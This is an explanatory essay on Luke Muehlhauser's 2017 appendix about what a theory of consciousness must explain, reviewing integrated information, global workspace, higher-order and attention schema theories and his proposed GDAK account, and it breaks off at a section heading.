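# What a satisfying theory of consciousness must explain: Luke Muehlhauser's 2017 appendix and later progress

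## What the 2017 appendix asks a theory of consciousness to explain

Consciousness here means subjective experience, such as seeing red, feeling a toothache or dreaming. Philosophers call it phenomenal consciousness to distinguish it from being awake or self-aware. A theory of consciousness is meant to explain which processes, in brains and perhaps elsewhere, come with experience, and how. Dozens of such theories exist, but none is generally accepted.

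Luke Muehlhauser, writing from outside the field, set unusually demanding requirements for a theory of consciousness in Appendix B of his *2017 Report on Consciousness and Moral Patienthood*. He wrote the report for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving. The funder wanted to know which beings are "moral patients", meaning that they merit moral concern, so that it could judge the value of grants to help chickens or fish. Muehlhauser looked at one criterion, consciousness, and considered three ways to find out which animals have it: apply a theory of consciousness, tally features that might indicate consciousness, or look for something consciousness requires, such as a cortex. He thought a convincing theory was the most obvious way forward but found none, so he relied on the other two approaches and used the appendix to set out what was missing.

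The gap affected grantmaking. In June 2017, Muehlhauser wrote that the funder had already recommended more than $1 million in fish welfare grants because of his early findings. He had found no good reason to think that fish are much less likely than chickens to be conscious. A good theory might have supplied such a reason or shown that there was none.

Muehlhauser writes that his report runs to roughly 140,000 words because it covers a great deal of ground "with the shallowness of a non-expert". The only long-time specialist who gave him extensive comments was the philosopher David Chalmers, whose view of consciousness is about as far from his own as one could find. His readings of particular theories therefore deserve some caution, but his account of what a theory should do can be judged on its merits.

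### The definition and the four assumptions

Muehlhauser defines consciousness by example, a method he takes from the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel. The positive examples include sensory experiences, mental images, vivid emotions and dreams. The negative examples include the release of growth hormone and the brain's reaction to a picture that flashes by too quickly for anyone to see. Consciousness is the most obvious thing that the positive examples share and the negative ones lack. As a teenager, Muehlhauser would twist an ankle during a game and feel nothing until the play ended some seconds later. As far as he knows, his brain processed the injury unconsciously before he felt the pain. He allows that he may be wrong about the negative examples, since some part of his brain may have felt the pain before "he" did.

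The definition is neutral about what consciousness is. The report as a whole is not, and it rests on four assumptions:

- Physicalism: physical processes will fully explain consciousness.
- Functionalism: a system is conscious because of what its processes do, whatever it is made of.
- Illusionism: some seemingly central properties of experience are not real, so a theory must explain why they seem real. His comparison is the blind spot in each eye. Nobody needs to explain how vision manages to be continuous across it, because it isn't; the job is to explain why it seems so.
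- Fuzziness: no sharp line separates conscious beings from the rest, or conscious processes from unconscious ones within a single brain.

He holds the first three with confidence and the fourth with less. Appendix B relies on some of them more than others. It basically asks a theory to predict the features of experience, which requires none of the four, and even a dualist could accept that demand. The engineering test described below relies on functionalism, because it treats a robot that works in the right way as a candidate for consciousness. Illusionism changes what a theory has to explain. Experience seems to have intrinsic qualities that no account of mechanisms could capture, and an illusionist wants to know why it seems that way. Someone who thinks the qualities are real will say that such an explanation leaves the qualities themselves unexplained. The appendix barely uses fuzziness.

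### The explananda

The standard itself is short. A successful theory would show how its details predict, "with a fair amount of precision", the *explananda* of consciousness, meaning the specific features that a theory should explain. People know these features from their own experience or from reliable reports by others, for instance in experiments or after brain injury. Muehlhauser complains that existing theories explain too few of them, too loosely. Among the items the report mentions are these:

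- Blindsight. After certain brain injuries, people deny seeing anything in part of their visual field, yet can guess correctly whether an X or an O is there.
- Pain asymbolia. Some patients say that they feel pain and that it does not bother them.
- Auto-activation deficit. Some patients sit for hours doing nothing, without boredom, though they can answer questions and play cards when someone prompts them. One woman later explained that she had not spoken because she had "nothing to say".
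- The ineffability of qualia, the felt qualities of experience. Nobody can convey the look of red in words to a person who has never seen it.
- The plain fact that people report being conscious.
- The conviction that experience cannot be "just" brain activity.

The list deliberately mixes clinical oddities with things anyone can notice in everyday life. A theory built around vision experiments may explain blindsight well but fail to explain why people find consciousness mysterious, and Muehlhauser treats that puzzlement as data too.

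Muehlhauser never draws up a definitive list or says how much precision is "fair". In one appendix he tabulates nearly thirty varieties of experience, from synesthesia to locked-in syndrome, and cites older lists of requirements by other writers. Without a ranking, it is hard to say when a theory has explained enough. As part of a remedy, he proposes a large reference work on the features of human consciousness that need explaining. Each chapter would cover one condition, such as blindsight, lucid dreaming or absence seizures. Several specialists, ideally including some who disagree about what the studies mean, would write it together and describe the main experiments in detail, along with their flaws. New editions would follow every five to ten years. He also wants a neutral party to set out each major theory's predictions, argue for a list of key features to explain, and check the theories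 against it.

A theorist who relies on self-reports could easily end up explaining something that never happened. Muehlhauser distrusts most published studies he has not examined himself. He cites a 2015 project that repeated 100 psychology experiments, in which 97% of the originals had reported statistically significant results, compared with 36% of the repeats.

### A worked case: PANIC and blindsight

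To show what looseness means, Muehlhauser takes the philosopher Michael Tye's PANIC theory. It belongs to a family of theories on which a system is conscious if it represents things in the right way, where a representation is anything that carries information about something else. Tye holds that a mental state is conscious if it has Poised, Abstract, Nonconceptual, Intentional Content. "Intentional content" is philosophers' jargon for what a representation carries information about. The other three words are conditions on it:

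- Content is *poised* if it stands ready to affect beliefs and desires, as the sight of an apple can change a person's belief about whether there is fruit in the house.
- It is *abstract* if it concerns general properties and not particular objects. A hallucinated apple looks red and round though no apple is there.
- It is *nonconceptual* if it is finer-grained than the person's concepts. People can tell two neighbouring shades of red apart without having a concept for either.

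Blindsight seems to be a problem for such a theory. Information from the blind field reaches the patient's brain and guides correct guesses, so the patient is representing something, apparently without experience. Tye answers that this content is not poised, because the patient has no complete, unified representation of the visual field that could feed directly into beliefs. He points out that blindsight patients do not believe their own guesses.

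Tye's explanation of blindsight now depends on what counts as a belief, and Muehlhauser asks which concept of belief Tye has in mind. A patient's correct guess does not count as a belief, but presumably some other weakly held impressions do, such as the half-formed thought that the shape under the hedge at dusk was a cat. Until the theory specifies where the boundary lies and why, it can be fitted to blindsight after the fact but could not have predicted it.

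A precise account of "poised" content ought to predict the clinical details, including which abilities survive and which disappear. Schurger and Graziano (2022), in *Consciousness explained or described?*, note that a patient may guess the orientation of a bar better than chance and still fail to tell a square from a rectangle. Some patients may not respond at all unless prompted to guess.

Elsewhere in the report, Muehlhauser illustrates the kind of explanation he would accept instead. He imagines a simple video game whose hero has a programmed goal of reaching the exit. When an obstacle blocks the way, the program stores that fact as one of the hero's "beliefs". He doubts that the philosopher Peter Carruthers, who connects moral concern with frustrated desires, would think this harms the hero. A theorist would say something definite by explaining, in terms of code, why the stored fact doesn't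 count as a belief and what the programmer would have to change before it did.

### The magician and the engineers

The appendix begins its argument with a story from the neuroscientist Michael Graziano. A man at a magic show watches swords go through a box with a woman inside and asks his small son how the trick works. The boy replies that it's obvious: the magician makes it happen. Muehlhauser thinks theories of consciousness tend to end the same way, with a detailed description of some brain process followed by the claim that this process makes consciousness happen. That claim may be correct, but it doesn't explain how the process produces experience or, as he puts it more carefully in a footnote, how it *instantiates* experience.

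Graziano had also complained that an engineer given a certain theory would not see, even dimly, how its brain mechanism leads a person to announce a conscious experience. Muehlhauser turns this complaint into a general test of whether a team of software engineers, machine learning experts and roboticists, once told a theory, could see how to build a robot that works that way, given several years. The test combines three demands, and a theory can meet or fail each one separately.

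The first requirement is that engineers can use the theory to build a program. PANIC falls short of this because nobody has specified what they should program as a "belief".

The second part of the test is that one would expect the finished robot to be conscious. This is by far the weakest part, because no instrument detects consciousness, so the answer depends on who is asked. People who reject functionalism may deny that any robot is conscious, however good the theory.

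Third, the robot must believe or report that it is conscious, for reasons that trace back to its being conscious. A doll can play a recorded message saying that it has feelings, but the recording fully explains the message. The same objection would apply to a robot that was conscious but whose speech came from a separate script. This requirement does the most to distinguish an explanation from a magician's trick, because a theory must connect the experience with the talk about it. It is also the hardest to check, and Muehlhauser does not say what tracing a report to its cause would involve.

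### Later statements of what a theory must do

Graziano returned to his complaint in 2022 with the neuroscientist Aaron Schurger. They distinguish laws, which describe a regularity, from theories, which explain it. Newton's equation gives the gravitational force between two masses without explaining it; Einstein explained it with curved space-time. Schurger and Graziano reclassify three leading accounts of consciousness as proposed laws, because each specifies conditions under which consciousness happens but doesn't explain why it happens. Global neuronal workspace theory holds that information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it widely. Integrated information theory equates consciousness with integrated information. Higher-order theory holds that a mental state is conscious when the mind represents itself as being in that state.

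Schurger and Graziano's best example is the attentional blink, a brief lapse in which people miss a second item that comes soon after a first. They grant that workspace theory explains the lapse well. On this theory, the workspace holds one interpretation at a time and blocks its competitors. This explains why the second item drops out, but not why there is any experience of the first.

This doesn't independently confirm the appendix, since Muehlhauser borrowed the magician from Graziano, and the account that Schurger and Graziano single out as a true theory is Graziano's own. But the distinction between laws and theories does expose a weakness in Muehlhauser's wording. He asks for a theory that *predicts* the explananda, and a law can do that too. A sufficiently detailed law might match every item on his list and still be a magician. The engineering test rules it out, mainly through the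 requirement about reports. Schurger and Graziano also look for the minimal set of facts that a complete explanation must cover, whereas Muehlhauser keeps adding to his list.

Others dispute what would count as an explanation. Grinde (2023), in *Describing and explaining consciousness*, argues that consciousness is a biological feature, to be explained by its function and evolutionary history. That would explain why brains came to have experience, but not what an engineer would need to build to produce it. Ellia (2021), by contrast, argues that behaviour, function and neural correlates will never suffice, and that a theory must account in physical, causal terms for the structure of experience itself, such as the way that space feels extended. Muehlhauser's list could include that feature, but his emphasis on reports would not satisfy anyone who holds this view.

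In *Hard criteria for empirical theories of consciousness*, Doerig, Schurger and Herzog (2020) set aside the philosophical disputes, ask how data could rule a theory out, and apply four criteria to 13 theories.

| Criterion | What a theory must do |
|---|---|
| Paradigm cases | Explain cases with both a conscious and an unconscious version, such as a masked image that viewers see on some trials and miss on others |
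| Unfolding argument | If it ties consciousness to feedback loops between neurons, say how experiments could test this, given that a network without loops can produce identical behaviour |
| Small and large networks | Say whether networks of fewer than ten neurons are conscious and, if they are, why a brain is not billions of separate minds |
| Other systems | Say which systems besides awake humans are conscious |

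The fourth criterion is close to the question about fish that Muehlhauser started with. The first conflicts with his approach. His table of experiences includes psychedelic states and illusions like the rubber hand illusion, in which people come to feel that a fake hand belongs to them. Doerig and colleagues consider these poor evidence about consciousness as such, because the person is conscious throughout and only the content changes. Blindsight would still count as evidence under this criterion, but the ineffability of qualia would not, because it has no unconscious version to compare. A theory could therefore meet all four hard criteria without explaining half of Muehlhauser's explananda.

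The *Response to commentaries on 'hard criteria for empirical theories of consciousness'* reports broad agreement on the need for an unconscious comparison, but controversy over the other criteria. *Comparing theories of consciousness* records that some commentators thought the criteria favoured functionalism and so were not neutral between theories. *Quantifying empirical support for theories of consciousness*, from 2024, adds the more practical objection that a theory with a great deal of evidence scores the same as one with almost none if both meet the same criteria.

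More recent work has mostly widened the list of things to explain. Mudrik (2025) observes that many theories address what separates conscious from unconscious processing, but that researchers have given much less attention to how one experience differs from another. *Reflective analysis on empirical theories in consciousness*, also from 2025, compares four theories with features of experience drawn from careful reflection. In one example, a person looks at a half-filled glass first as an optimist and then as a pessimist. The two experiences differ even though the glass is the same, and Muehlhauser wanted theories to predict this type of detail.

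In 2017 Muehlhauser argued that if most researchers found the existing theories promising, the field would have narrowed by then. It has not narrowed much since. *Naturalizing perceptual experience* (2026) counts four dominant theories and many rivals. One reason, according to *Methodological issues in consciousness research* (2025), is that supporters of different theories disagree about what they are explaining. Nearly all of them say that there is "something it is like" to be conscious, but they disagree about what that means and how much of it there is. The reference work would have the same problem, because its contributors might agree on exactly what blindsight patients say but disagree about what it is evidence of.

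## Why existing theories fell short, and what they have added since

Appendix B discusses temporal binding, integrated information theory (IIT) and global workspace theory (GWT). Muehlhauser argues that all three fail to "go far enough". He finds it quite plausible that consciousness depends on integrated information and on higher-order representation, and he wouldn't be surprised if it needed a global workspace too. But he thinks that even all of these ideas combined would not explain most of the known features of experience with decent precision. He guesses that most of the theories' leading supporters would agree, since scientists normally propose a simple model and fill in the details later.

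### Temporal binding

A red ball rolling past excites separate groups of neurons for its colour, shape and motion, yet people see one ball. In 1990 Francis Crick and Christof Koch suggested that these neurons fire in synchrony many times a second, and that this synchrony makes the perception conscious.

Graziano granted that synchrony may help neurons pass information along, but he saw no reason why better-transmitted information should come with an inner feeling. He had this theory in mind when he complained about the engineer. Muehlhauser thinks Graziano is "too harsh", because Crick and Koch did more than Graziano admits to connect their model with the features of experience. But Muehlhauser agrees that they left most of the work undone.

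Crick and Koch later dropped the theory. By 2004 they no longer thought synchronised firing was sufficient for consciousness, and suspected that it merely helps one coalition of neurons win out over others. Koch has since endorsed IIT (Schwitzgebel 2026, *AI and Consciousness*).

### Integrated information theory

Giulio Tononi, the neuroscientist behind integrated information theory (IIT), starts with experience and asks what a physical system must be like to have it, whereas most theorists start with the brain and ask which of its processes are conscious. Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues (2023) set out the theory's current mathematics in *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0*. They list five properties they believe every conceivable experience has, and turn each into a requirement that a conscious system must meet.

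| Every experience is | So the system must |
|---|---|
| Intrinsic: it exists for whoever has it | Affect itself, and not only its surroundings |
| Specific: it is this experience and no other | Be in a state that picks out a particular cause and effect within the system |
| Unified: nobody sees the left half of a room separately from the right | Do this as a whole, so that cutting it into parts loses something |
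| Definite: it contains what it contains and nothing more | Have a definite border, drawn around the units that hold together most strongly |
| Structured: a body on a bed in a room | Contain groups of units with their own causes and effects, which overlap |

McQueen (2019), in *Illusionist Integrated Information Theory*, doubts that the properties even suggest the requirements, let alone entail them. Albantakis and colleagues call the step from properties to requirements an "inference to a good explanation" and don't claim to prove it.

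McQueen illustrates integration with two units, A and B, each either on or off. At every step, each unit copies the other's state. If A is on and B is off, then A will be off and B on at the next step. The pair could have had four next states and its present state leaves only one, so it carries log₂ 4 − log₂ 1 = 2 bits of information about its own future. Taken separately, neither unit carries any information about its own future, because its next state depends entirely on the other unit. Integrated information is the information the whole carries beyond that carried by its parts, which here is 2 − (0 + 0) = 2 bits.

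Suppose instead that each unit copies itself. The pair still carries 2 bits, but each unit now carries 1 bit about its own future, so separating them loses nothing (2 − (1 + 1) = 0). The two pairs are equally predictable and differ only in their wiring, yet on this measure the first is very slightly conscious, while the second is not conscious as a pair.

This measure is a simplified version of the full Φ, which also involves taking the system's past into account, finding the weakest place to cut the system, and then adding up the contributions of all the irreducible causes, effects and overlaps inside it. Φ depends heavily on how the units are wired. Albantakis and colleagues compare networks of six units, all in the same state. A ring in which each unit copies its neighbour has a Φ of 7.65, whereas a cross-connected lattice has a Φ of 11,452.

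#### Integrated but unconscious

Graziano objects that nearly everything complex in the brain depends on integrated information, including much that people never experience. Anaesthesia reduces both integration and consciousness, but it also impairs most other functions, so the link is weak evidence for IIT. Graziano concludes that IIT is practically unfalsifiable. Muehlhauser makes the milder objection that IIT does little to explain why some brain processes are conscious and others aren't.

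IIT's best answer is its requirement of a definite border. A set of units is conscious only if it is more integrated than any set that overlaps with it. In one six-unit example, the whole network scores 0.15 and four of its units score 0.27, so only those four count as conscious. Tononi's group thinks something similar happens in the brain, where a dense lattice towards the back of the cortex may outscore the brain as a whole. The cerebellum has several times more neurons than the cortex but, as far as anyone can tell, contributes nothing to consciousness. A theory should explain this, since neuron counts alone would have predicted the opposite. The group's explanation is that the cerebellum's wiring divides it into small modules, which have a low Φ.

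But on this answer, each leftover region can still form a small conscious system of its own. McQueen accepts that the cerebellum would contain pockets of consciousness. Muehlhauser had already noted in 2017 that, as far as he could tell, IIT's supporters think many supposedly unconscious processes are conscious without "us" being aware of them. He granted that a well-confirmed theory could justify such claims, but he didn't think that IIT did.

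#### The conscious grid

In 2014 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson described a network of simple logic gates that does nothing intelligent but has an enormous Φ. He wired it as an "expander graph", in which every group of gates has many links to the rest, so the network can't be divided without cutting many of them. Aaronson took this as a refutation of the theory. Tononi replied that the network would indeed be enormously conscious. Even a flat grid of identical gates can have a higher Φ than a human brain if it is big enough.

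Tononi replied that intuitions about strange systems are poor evidence, and that a theory should first be validated on human brains. He invited Aaronson to stare at a blank wall, arguing that a person who does this is doing almost nothing yet has a rich experience of space stretching in every direction. He suggested that a grid might have a similar experience.

Muehlhauser mentions this objection only in passing, and unlike the rest of the appendix's case, it is about whether IIT is true. McQueen thinks the grid also makes the hard problem worse. Someone who can't see why a brain is conscious can blame their ignorance of its details, but they could know all about the grid's wiring and still easily imagine it without experience.

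McQueen's solution is to combine IIT with illusionism. In his version, integrated information is real and introspection detects it, but misrepresents it as having ineffable felt qualities. On this view nothing has such qualities, so IIT no longer implies that a grid does. Tononi would not accept this, because he treats the existence of experience as the one thing nobody can doubt.

#### Reports, and the rejection of functionalism

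Graziano's other objection is that IIT doesn't explain how people can report being conscious. To report something, the brain must encode it in signals that reach the speech circuits. It isn't enough for consciousness to be present in a brain with integrated information, since synapses and blood vessels are also present and nobody can introspect on those. IIT provides no mechanism that encodes the fact of being conscious, as opposed to the fact that the apple is green. Muehlhauser adds that Tononi's group has written about reports, but that he couldn't work out how their account predicts the particular things people say.

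Tononi's group would reply that this is the wrong thing to ask of a theory of consciousness. As Albantakis and colleagues put it, "Being is not doing". They describe three small circuits that each open a tollbooth gate after eight coins. The circuits behave identically, but their internal causes and effects differ, and so would their consciousness. IIT thus rejects functionalism, one of Muehlhauser's starting assumptions. According to IIT, engineers would have to build the right physical wiring to make a robot conscious, because programming the right behaviour would not be enough.

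#### Why space feels extended

Since 2017, IIT's supporters have tried to derive one feature of experience in detail, as Muehlhauser asked. In *Why Does Space Feel the Way it Does?* (2019), Haun and Tononi chose space because people can examine its structure by introspection. Blue just looks blue, but a night sky seems to consist of countless spots, from the size of a star to the size of the whole sky. Every spot overlaps itself, partly overlaps other spots, merges with them into larger ones, and contains or lies within others. Haun and Tononi argue that these relations make the sky feel extended, and that they hold even when the sky is completely dark.

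Haun and Tononi then simulated a row of eight on/off units, all switched off, with each connected to itself and its immediate neighbours. They found that 133 of the 255 possible groups of units have a cause and an effect within the row that any cut would change. These groups correspond to the spots, and their causes and effects overlap in the same ways as the spots. Parts of the visual cortex have a similar grid-like layout, so the explanation at least points to a real place in the brain.

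It also predicts, surprisingly, that experienced space should warp if the connections between these neurons change, even if the neurons' activity stays the same. Albantakis and colleagues make the related claim that an inactive neuron still contributes to experience, because it could have fired, but a disabled neuron does not. In their five-unit example, switching one unit off lowers Φ somewhat, while disabling it cuts Φ from about 22 to 3.35. A brain with almost no activity could therefore be vividly conscious of empty space.

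This is progress by Muehlhauser's standard, since the account is exact and could turn out to be wrong. But the simulation is tiny, and the same people who built the network also wrote the description of space that it matches. *Consciousness and the fallacy of misplaced objectivity*, a 2021 paper by IIT proponents, presents the relations between spots as true of every conceivable spatial experience, which is a strong claim to base on introspection. Tononi and Boly (2025), in *Integrated Information Theory*, claim that cause-effect structure accounts for all the properties of an experience. So far, the detailed work covers space, with early attempts at the flow of time and the perception of objects.

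The work on space also makes the problem with reports worse. *Of maps and grids*, also from 2021, compares a grid with a simpler "map" that lacks the sideways connections. Both can steer an eye towards a bright dot equally well, but only the grid has the structure that supposedly feels like space. IIT's supporters think this shows what a functional explanation leaves out, but Muehlhauser would see it as a warning sign. If a system without the experience can behave in the same way, the experience isn't needed to explain the behaviour, including saying "space looks extended to me".

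### Global workspace theory

GWT begins with the observation that much of the mind's work happens in specialised modules that share little information. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, for example, two equal lines look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends, even after the viewer has measured them. The viewer's knowledge that the lines are equal doesn't reach the module that estimates length.

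Bernard Baars proposed in the 1980s that the mind also has a shared workspace, like a message board. Modules compete to post on it, and whatever gets posted becomes available to all the others for uses such as planning, memory and speech. In his theory, posted content is conscious, while the rest stays in its module and is processed in a fixed way.

Stanislas Dehaene's neural version adds a physical mechanism, in which certain neurons with long axons link distant parts of the brain. A faint or very brief image excites the visual areas and then fades. A stronger one crosses a threshold and sets off "ignition", a burst of activity that sustains itself as the long-range neurons excite one another. When someone looks at the Mona Lisa, neurons that code for the face, the meaning of the picture and memories of it exchange signals until their activity settles into one interpretation, which lasts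 for a few tenths of a second. For Dehaene, becoming conscious of that interpretation means broadcasting it.

Muehlhauser accepts that all this may be right, but asks how pooling information produces an experience, why pooling makes the brain insist that it is conscious of some things and not others, and why it leads people to feel that there is a hard problem.

GWT largely meets the requirement that engineers can build it. Baars, Stan Franklin and others have built much of it into a software architecture called LIDA, and Muehlhauser cites their work as a precedent for his own plan. GWT also partly explains reports, because broadcast content reaches the speech system. This explains why someone would say "there's a face", but not why they would say "I'm having an experience of a face, and no brain process could be the same thing as that".

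In *Consciousness and the Brain* (2014), Dehaene answers that the hard problem will evaporate as people's intuitions catch up with the science. He compares it to vitalism, the belief that living things need a special life force, which biologists gradually stopped needing. Rosenthal and Weisberg argue more fully in *Concepts and Definitions of Consciousness* that the hard problem arises only for people who start with a concept of consciousness that rules out explaining it in other terms, and that nobody has to start with that concept. People usually defend such a concept with thought experiments, such as those about zombies, which are physically identical to people but have no experience. Judging whether zombies are possible would require imagining a completed science of the brain. Nobody can do that, so the intuition that they are possible may reflect only present ignorance.

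Muehlhauser could accept nearly all of this. As an illusionist, he too thinks that the intuition behind the hard problem is misleading. But he thinks a theory of consciousness must also explain how that intuition arose, and Dehaene's prediction that it will fade doesn't do that. Muehlhauser also draws a different lesson from the history of biology. Early theories of mysterious things tend to be simple because nobody yet knows enough to propose a complicated one. Life turned out to be far more complicated than the early theories suggested, and he expects the same of consciousness.

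Later in 2017, Dehaene argued with Sid Kouider and Hakwan Lau, a leading supporter of higher-order theory, that a machine would behave as though it were conscious if it combined broadcasting with self-monitoring. Self-monitoring means that the machine keeps track of its own processing and how reliable it is. They expected such a machine to know that it was seeing something and how confident to be, and thought it might hallucinate if the monitoring broke down. Schwitzgebel summarises their view as the claim that self-driving cars could be conscious after a few straightforward changes. The proposal comes closer to explaining why a system would describe itself as seeing, and not just describe what it sees. However, most of that explanation depends on self-monitoring, which comes from higher-order theory rather than from the workspace.

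### Higher-order theories

Muehlhauser says almost nothing about higher-order theories in the appendix. He only names them, in one line, among the theories about which he "could make similar comments". What follows applies his standard to them, but it is not his own critique.

Rosenthal and Weisberg start from the everyday observation that a mental state isn't conscious if the person is in no way aware of being in it. On their account, a conscious perception of red takes two steps. First the visual system represents something red, and then a further state represents the person as seeing red, which makes the seeing conscious. The further state doesn't have to be conscious itself, so there is no endless regress. In blindsight, the first step happens without the second.

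The higher-order theory explains reports of experience better than the other theories do. The higher-order state already has the content "I am seeing red", so it needs only to be connected to speech. A robot built this way would represent itself as seeing red, and this would cause it to say that it sees red. According to the theory, the same self-representation would also make it conscious.

The theory's weak point is its imprecision. Rosenthal and Weisberg say that the person must represent the state "appropriately", and the theory depends heavily on what that word means. A computer's activity log represents the computer as being in certain states. This presumably doesn't count as appropriate representation, but engineers would need to know what to add. Muehlhauser suspects that even a complicated form of self-representation might fit into an insect's small nerve clusters, while others think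 that higher-order theories make consciousness rare. If the theory allows both readings, it doesn't specify the mechanism precisely enough to settle which animals have it.

Lau's more recent version, perceptual reality monitoring, is more specific. The brain needs to determine whether activity in the visual cortex comes from the world, from imagination or from random noise, and Lau proposes a mechanism that does this. The person consciously sees something when the mechanism classes the activity as a reliable sign of what is out there now. If it classes the activity as noise, the person sees nothing, though the information may still guide a guess.

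Engineers would have a fair idea of where to start, because machine-learning systems that tell real images from generated ones already exist. The proposal also addresses the difference between seeing an apple and imagining one. Seeing feels like contact with something present, as one would expect if the mechanism has marked the signal as real. In blindsight, the mechanism would misclassify a usable signal as noise, so patients would guess correctly without believing their guesses. Tye had to stipulate that difference, whereas here it follows from the mechanism.

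Lau's mechanism would explain why a seen apple seems real, but not why its redness seems like something no mechanism could produce. Muehlhauser wanted a theory to explain that impression too, and he slightly favored Graziano's attention schema theory mainly because it tries to.

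## The account Muehlhauser proposed and the program built to illustrate it

Muehlhauser didn't have a satisfying theory of his own, but Appendix B describes how he would try to build one if he studied consciousness for a living. He would start with Michael Graziano's attention schema theory (AST) and fill its gaps with ideas from Gary Drescher, David Armstrong and François Kammerer. He calls the result the GDAK account, after the initials of the four surnames.

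| Source | Idea | What it should explain |
|---|---|---|
| Graziano | The brain keeps a simplified model of its own attention | Why people claim to be aware of things |
| Drescher | The mind can tell sensations apart but can't analyse them | Why nobody can put the look of red into words |
| Armstrong | People mistake not noticing something for noticing that it is absent | Why experience seems not to be brain activity |
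| Kammerer | The mind's built-in theory of experience has no room for an illusory experience | Why illusionism is hard even to make sense of |

Muehlhauser proposed the combination in response to Nicole Marinsek and Michael Gazzaniga's complaint that illusionists call consciousness a trick without showing how the trick works. They had also said that there may be many small illusions, each with its own mechanism. Muehlhauser only sketches the account, giving Armstrong and Kammerer about a sentence each and suggesting that algorithms "inspired by" their ideas might work.

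### Graziano: why people claim to be aware

The brain uses a rough internal model of the body to control movement. In *A Mechanistic Theory of Consciousness*, Graziano and Webb propose that it also models attention, the process that strengthens some signals at the expense of others. When someone attends to an apple, vast numbers of neurons compete, but a model can help with control without including them. It may represent little more than a self that has somehow taken hold of an apple. A person who relies on this model will claim to be aware of the apple. In *We Are Machines That Claim to Be Conscious* (2019), Graziano adds that a machine that makes such claims can't discover by introspection that they come from computation, because introspection only gives it access to the same internal data.

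David Chalmers thinks a model of this type could be part of the explanation. But he points out in *The Meta-Problem of Consciousness* (2018) that Graziano occasionally says the model depicts awareness as "ethereal" without really explaining why. A model can leave out the neurons without implying that awareness is non-physical. Chalmers also doubts that attention is what the brain is modelling. People are surprised to learn that any perception is unconscious, whether or not they were attending, so the model may cover perception in general.

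The writer Brian Tomasik raised a different problem, suggesting that Windows Task Manager seems to satisfy much of Graziano's broad theory. Task Manager shows which programs are running and how much of the processor each one uses, so it is a simplified model of how the computer divides up its resources. Graziano could answer that the brain uses its model to control attention, whereas Windows doesn't use Task Manager to control what runs. But a programmer could easily add that feature, and few people would then think the computer was conscious. Muehlhauser accepts that his complaint about vague psychological terms in other theories also applies to AST.

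### Drescher: why nobody can describe red

Drescher, an artificial intelligence researcher, compares the felt qualities of experience to "gensyms" in the programming language Lisp. A gensym is a symbol with no parts or properties that the program can detect, apart from its identity. The program can check whether two gensyms are the same, but if they differ, it can't determine how.

In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Gary Drescher, July 18, 2016* (2016), Drescher combines this idea with what he calls the Cartesian Camcorder, an internal memory that records mental events and plays them back to the rest of the mind. He thinks being conscious of an event consists in this playback. If the recording captures only that two sensations differ, the person can tell red from green but can't describe the difference.

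Drescher thinks ineffability comes from a person's lack of access to their own mind, though philosophers often link it to privileged access. A scientist could in principle find the pattern of neural activity behind someone's sensation of red, but the person having the sensation cannot.

Bare gensyms are too simple for colour, because people also know that orange is closer to red than to blue. The conversation therefore turns to a version that passes along only the distances between colours. Muehlhauser adds the familiar point that people can distinguish far more shades than they have concepts for.

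Chalmers objects to all explanations of this kind. People can't introspect on how their brains store the belief that Canberra is in Australia either, yet that belief doesn't seem mysterious to them in the way red does. One possible answer is that a belief has parts to talk about, such as Canberra and Australia, whereas the mind represents red as a simple quality. But then the explanation depends on why the mind represents red that way, and people's inability to introspect on the mechanism doesn't explain that by itself.

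### Armstrong: why experience seems not to be brain activity

In a stage illusion, a woman stands in front of a dark background with a black cloth over her head. The audience doesn't see her head, so she appears not to have one. In *The headless woman illusion and the defence of materialism* (1968), Armstrong argued that introspection misleads people in the same way. They don't perceive their experiences as brain processes, so they seem to perceive that their experiences are *not* brain processes. If he is right, experience would seem non-physical even if it were entirely physical.

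Chalmers replies that people don't usually make this mistake. When one person's head blocks the view of another's, nobody sees a headless body. Someone with no idea how a computer works doesn't get the impression that its workings are non-physical. Armstrong's idea needs a further condition for when a failure to notice becomes an impression of absence, and Muehlhauser doesn't provide one.

### Kammerer: why illusionism seems incoherent

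People readily accept that the two lines in the Müller-Lyer illusion are the same length, even though the lines still look different. They find it much harder to accept that experience is an illusion. In *The illusion of conscious experience*, Kammerer argues that this difficulty isn't just due to how strongly people believe that they have experiences. He is extremely confident that he has two hands, but he can easily imagine that he is hallucinating them, whereas he finds it very hard even to imagine that he seems to be experiencing red but isn't.

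Kammerer's theory, which Muehlhauser borrowed, explains this by the way people understand illusions. According to Kammerer, everyone is born with a rough theory of mind in which the world appears to us through experiences. In this inborn theory, having an illusion of a rose means being affected just as one would be by a real rose, when there is no rose. Having an illusion of an experience of red would then mean being affected just as one is when one really has that experience, without having it. This is a contradiction, because anyone affected in that way *is* having the experience. The contradiction comes from the inborn theory, which may be false.

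People can still make some mistakes about their experience. Kammerer discusses a blindfolded student who expects a razor at his throat and judges that he is in pain, then realises he is only feeling an icicle. This mistake is easy to imagine because the student misjudges a sensation he really has. It is much harder to imagine that everything seemed to him exactly as if he were in pain when he wasn't.

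Chalmers thinks this explains some of the resistance to illusionism but depends too much on the concept of an illusion. People are just as unwilling to accept the statement that nobody has any experiences, which doesn't use that concept. Kammerer doesn't offer evidence that the mind contains such a theory. He argues only that, if it does, illusionism would seem absurd even if it were true.

### From toy programs to predictions

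Muehlhauser wanted to find out whether these ideas work by programming them. His plan had six steps:

1. Write toy programs that contain key parts of the GDAK account. He imagined something 5 to 100 times as large and complicated as a short program Tomasik had written to illustrate the hard problem.
2. If that seemed productive, work with engineers on a fuller design for an agent in a simple 3D world. Publish the code and explain which features of consciousness it accounts for.
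3. Look for features of everyday experience that the design misses, including people's confusion about consciousness, and add them.
4. Do the same for reliable reports from other people, such as participants in experiments and patients with brain injuries.
5. Invite critics to say what the design still fails to explain, and revise it.
6. Use it to predict what people will report in new experiments, run the experiments, and revise it again.

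The final step would make this more than a demonstration, since the first five steps could produce a program that simply fits what people already say.

But Muehlhauser wasn't sure that anyone could run the finished program. Building an agent that talked about its experiences like a human might require solving nearly every other problem in artificial intelligence first. The programmers would have to leave some parts as "black boxes", whose job they could describe but whose code they couldn't write. He hoped that these would be general abilities, such as learning, rather than anything specific to consciousness. Because researchers couldn't compute the design's predictions, they would have to argue for them and could disagree, which would weaken the plan's main advantage. In a footnote, he also raises the ethical problem of building machines that might be conscious.

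### The agent

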